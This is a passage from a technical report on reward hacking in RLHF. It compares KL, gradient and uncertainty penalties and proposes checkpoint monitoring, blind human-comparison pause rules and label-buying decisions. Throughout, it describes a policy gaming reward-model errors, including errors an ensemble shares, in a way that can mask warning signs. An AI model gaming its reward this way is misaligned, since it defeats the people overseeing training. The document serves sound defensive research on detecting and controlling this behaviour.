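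Some alternatives to the KL penalty need no uncertainty estimate. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a penalty on steep gradients did better than a KL penalty across three sizes of Qwen2.5. With the strongest reward model, periodically resetting the reference model did slightly better than the gradient penalty. An uncertainty method therefore has to outperform these simpler options, not just training with no protection.

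For now, the most defensible choice is to combine a small KL penalty with an uncertainty method. The KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward model's output, so it also slows the policy's drift toward responses that the reward model scores wrongly with high confidence, though it slows improvements too.

### Controls for the training lead

None of these experiments tested rules for people in charge of a run, so the following controls are proposals. At each checkpoint, the lead should plot:

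| What to plot | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average reward before the penalty, and the average penalty, as separate lines | The penalty grows faster than the reward |
| Reward model's accuracy on fresh human comparisons of the policy's responses | Accuracy falls toward 50% |
| Spread of an ensemble that plays no part in training | The spread rises well above its starting level |
| KL divergence from the reference model | It keeps growing while people see no improvement |
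| Length, share of lists, and copied text | They leave the range found in responses that people preferred |

The third row requires a separate ensemble because penalizing an ensemble's variance makes that variance less useful as a warning. When Coste and colleagues trained on the mean of their ensemble with noisy labels, the variance among its members grew to about 2.5 times its starting level. With a variance penalty, it rose by only about 20%. Such a small rise could mean the penalty is working, or that the policy has found errors all the members share.

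The decision to pause training should depend on people's judgments. At each checkpoint, raters can compare 400 pairs of responses, each with one from the new checkpoint and one from the last approved checkpoint, without knowing which is which. The lead pauses the run if the new responses win fewer than 200 comparisons. If people prefer the new checkpoint 55% of the time, this rule pauses the run by mistake about 2% of the time. If they prefer it only 45% of the time, the rule correctly pauses the run about 98% of the time. Over 20 such checkpoints with a 55% preference rate, the chance of at least one mistaken pause is about one in three, so the lead should confirm each pause with a second batch before discarding any training. A sudden jump in one of the other plots is a reason to run the next comparison early.

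**When to buy labels.** The next step depends on both the comparison and the uncertainty:

| | Uncertainty has stayed low | Uncertainty has risen |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the new checkpoint | Continue. | Continue, and buy labels for the uncertain responses, because the penalty may be suppressing good ones. |
| People prefer the old checkpoint | Return to the old one. Find what the errors have in common and buy labels for that pattern. A larger penalty won't help. | Return to the old one. Buy labels for the uncertain responses, or raise the penalty if labels are too expensive. |

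Collecting more preference labels is often more useful than limiting policy optimization. In experiments by Ono and colleagues, their method helped most when the reward model was trained on only 116,000 comparisons, and its advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

The person responsible for the human comparisons should set the uncertainty penalty $\lambda$ before the run starts, because whoever answers for the run's reward has a reason to choose a small penalty that makes the reward look higher. To choose the value, that person can sample 32 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, pick the best response to each prompt under several values of $\lambda$, and have raters compare the picks. A rough search should be enough, since Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked about equally well. The training lead can ask for a change during the run, but should have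 to show new human comparisons that support it, and the team should record the old value, the new value and the reason.
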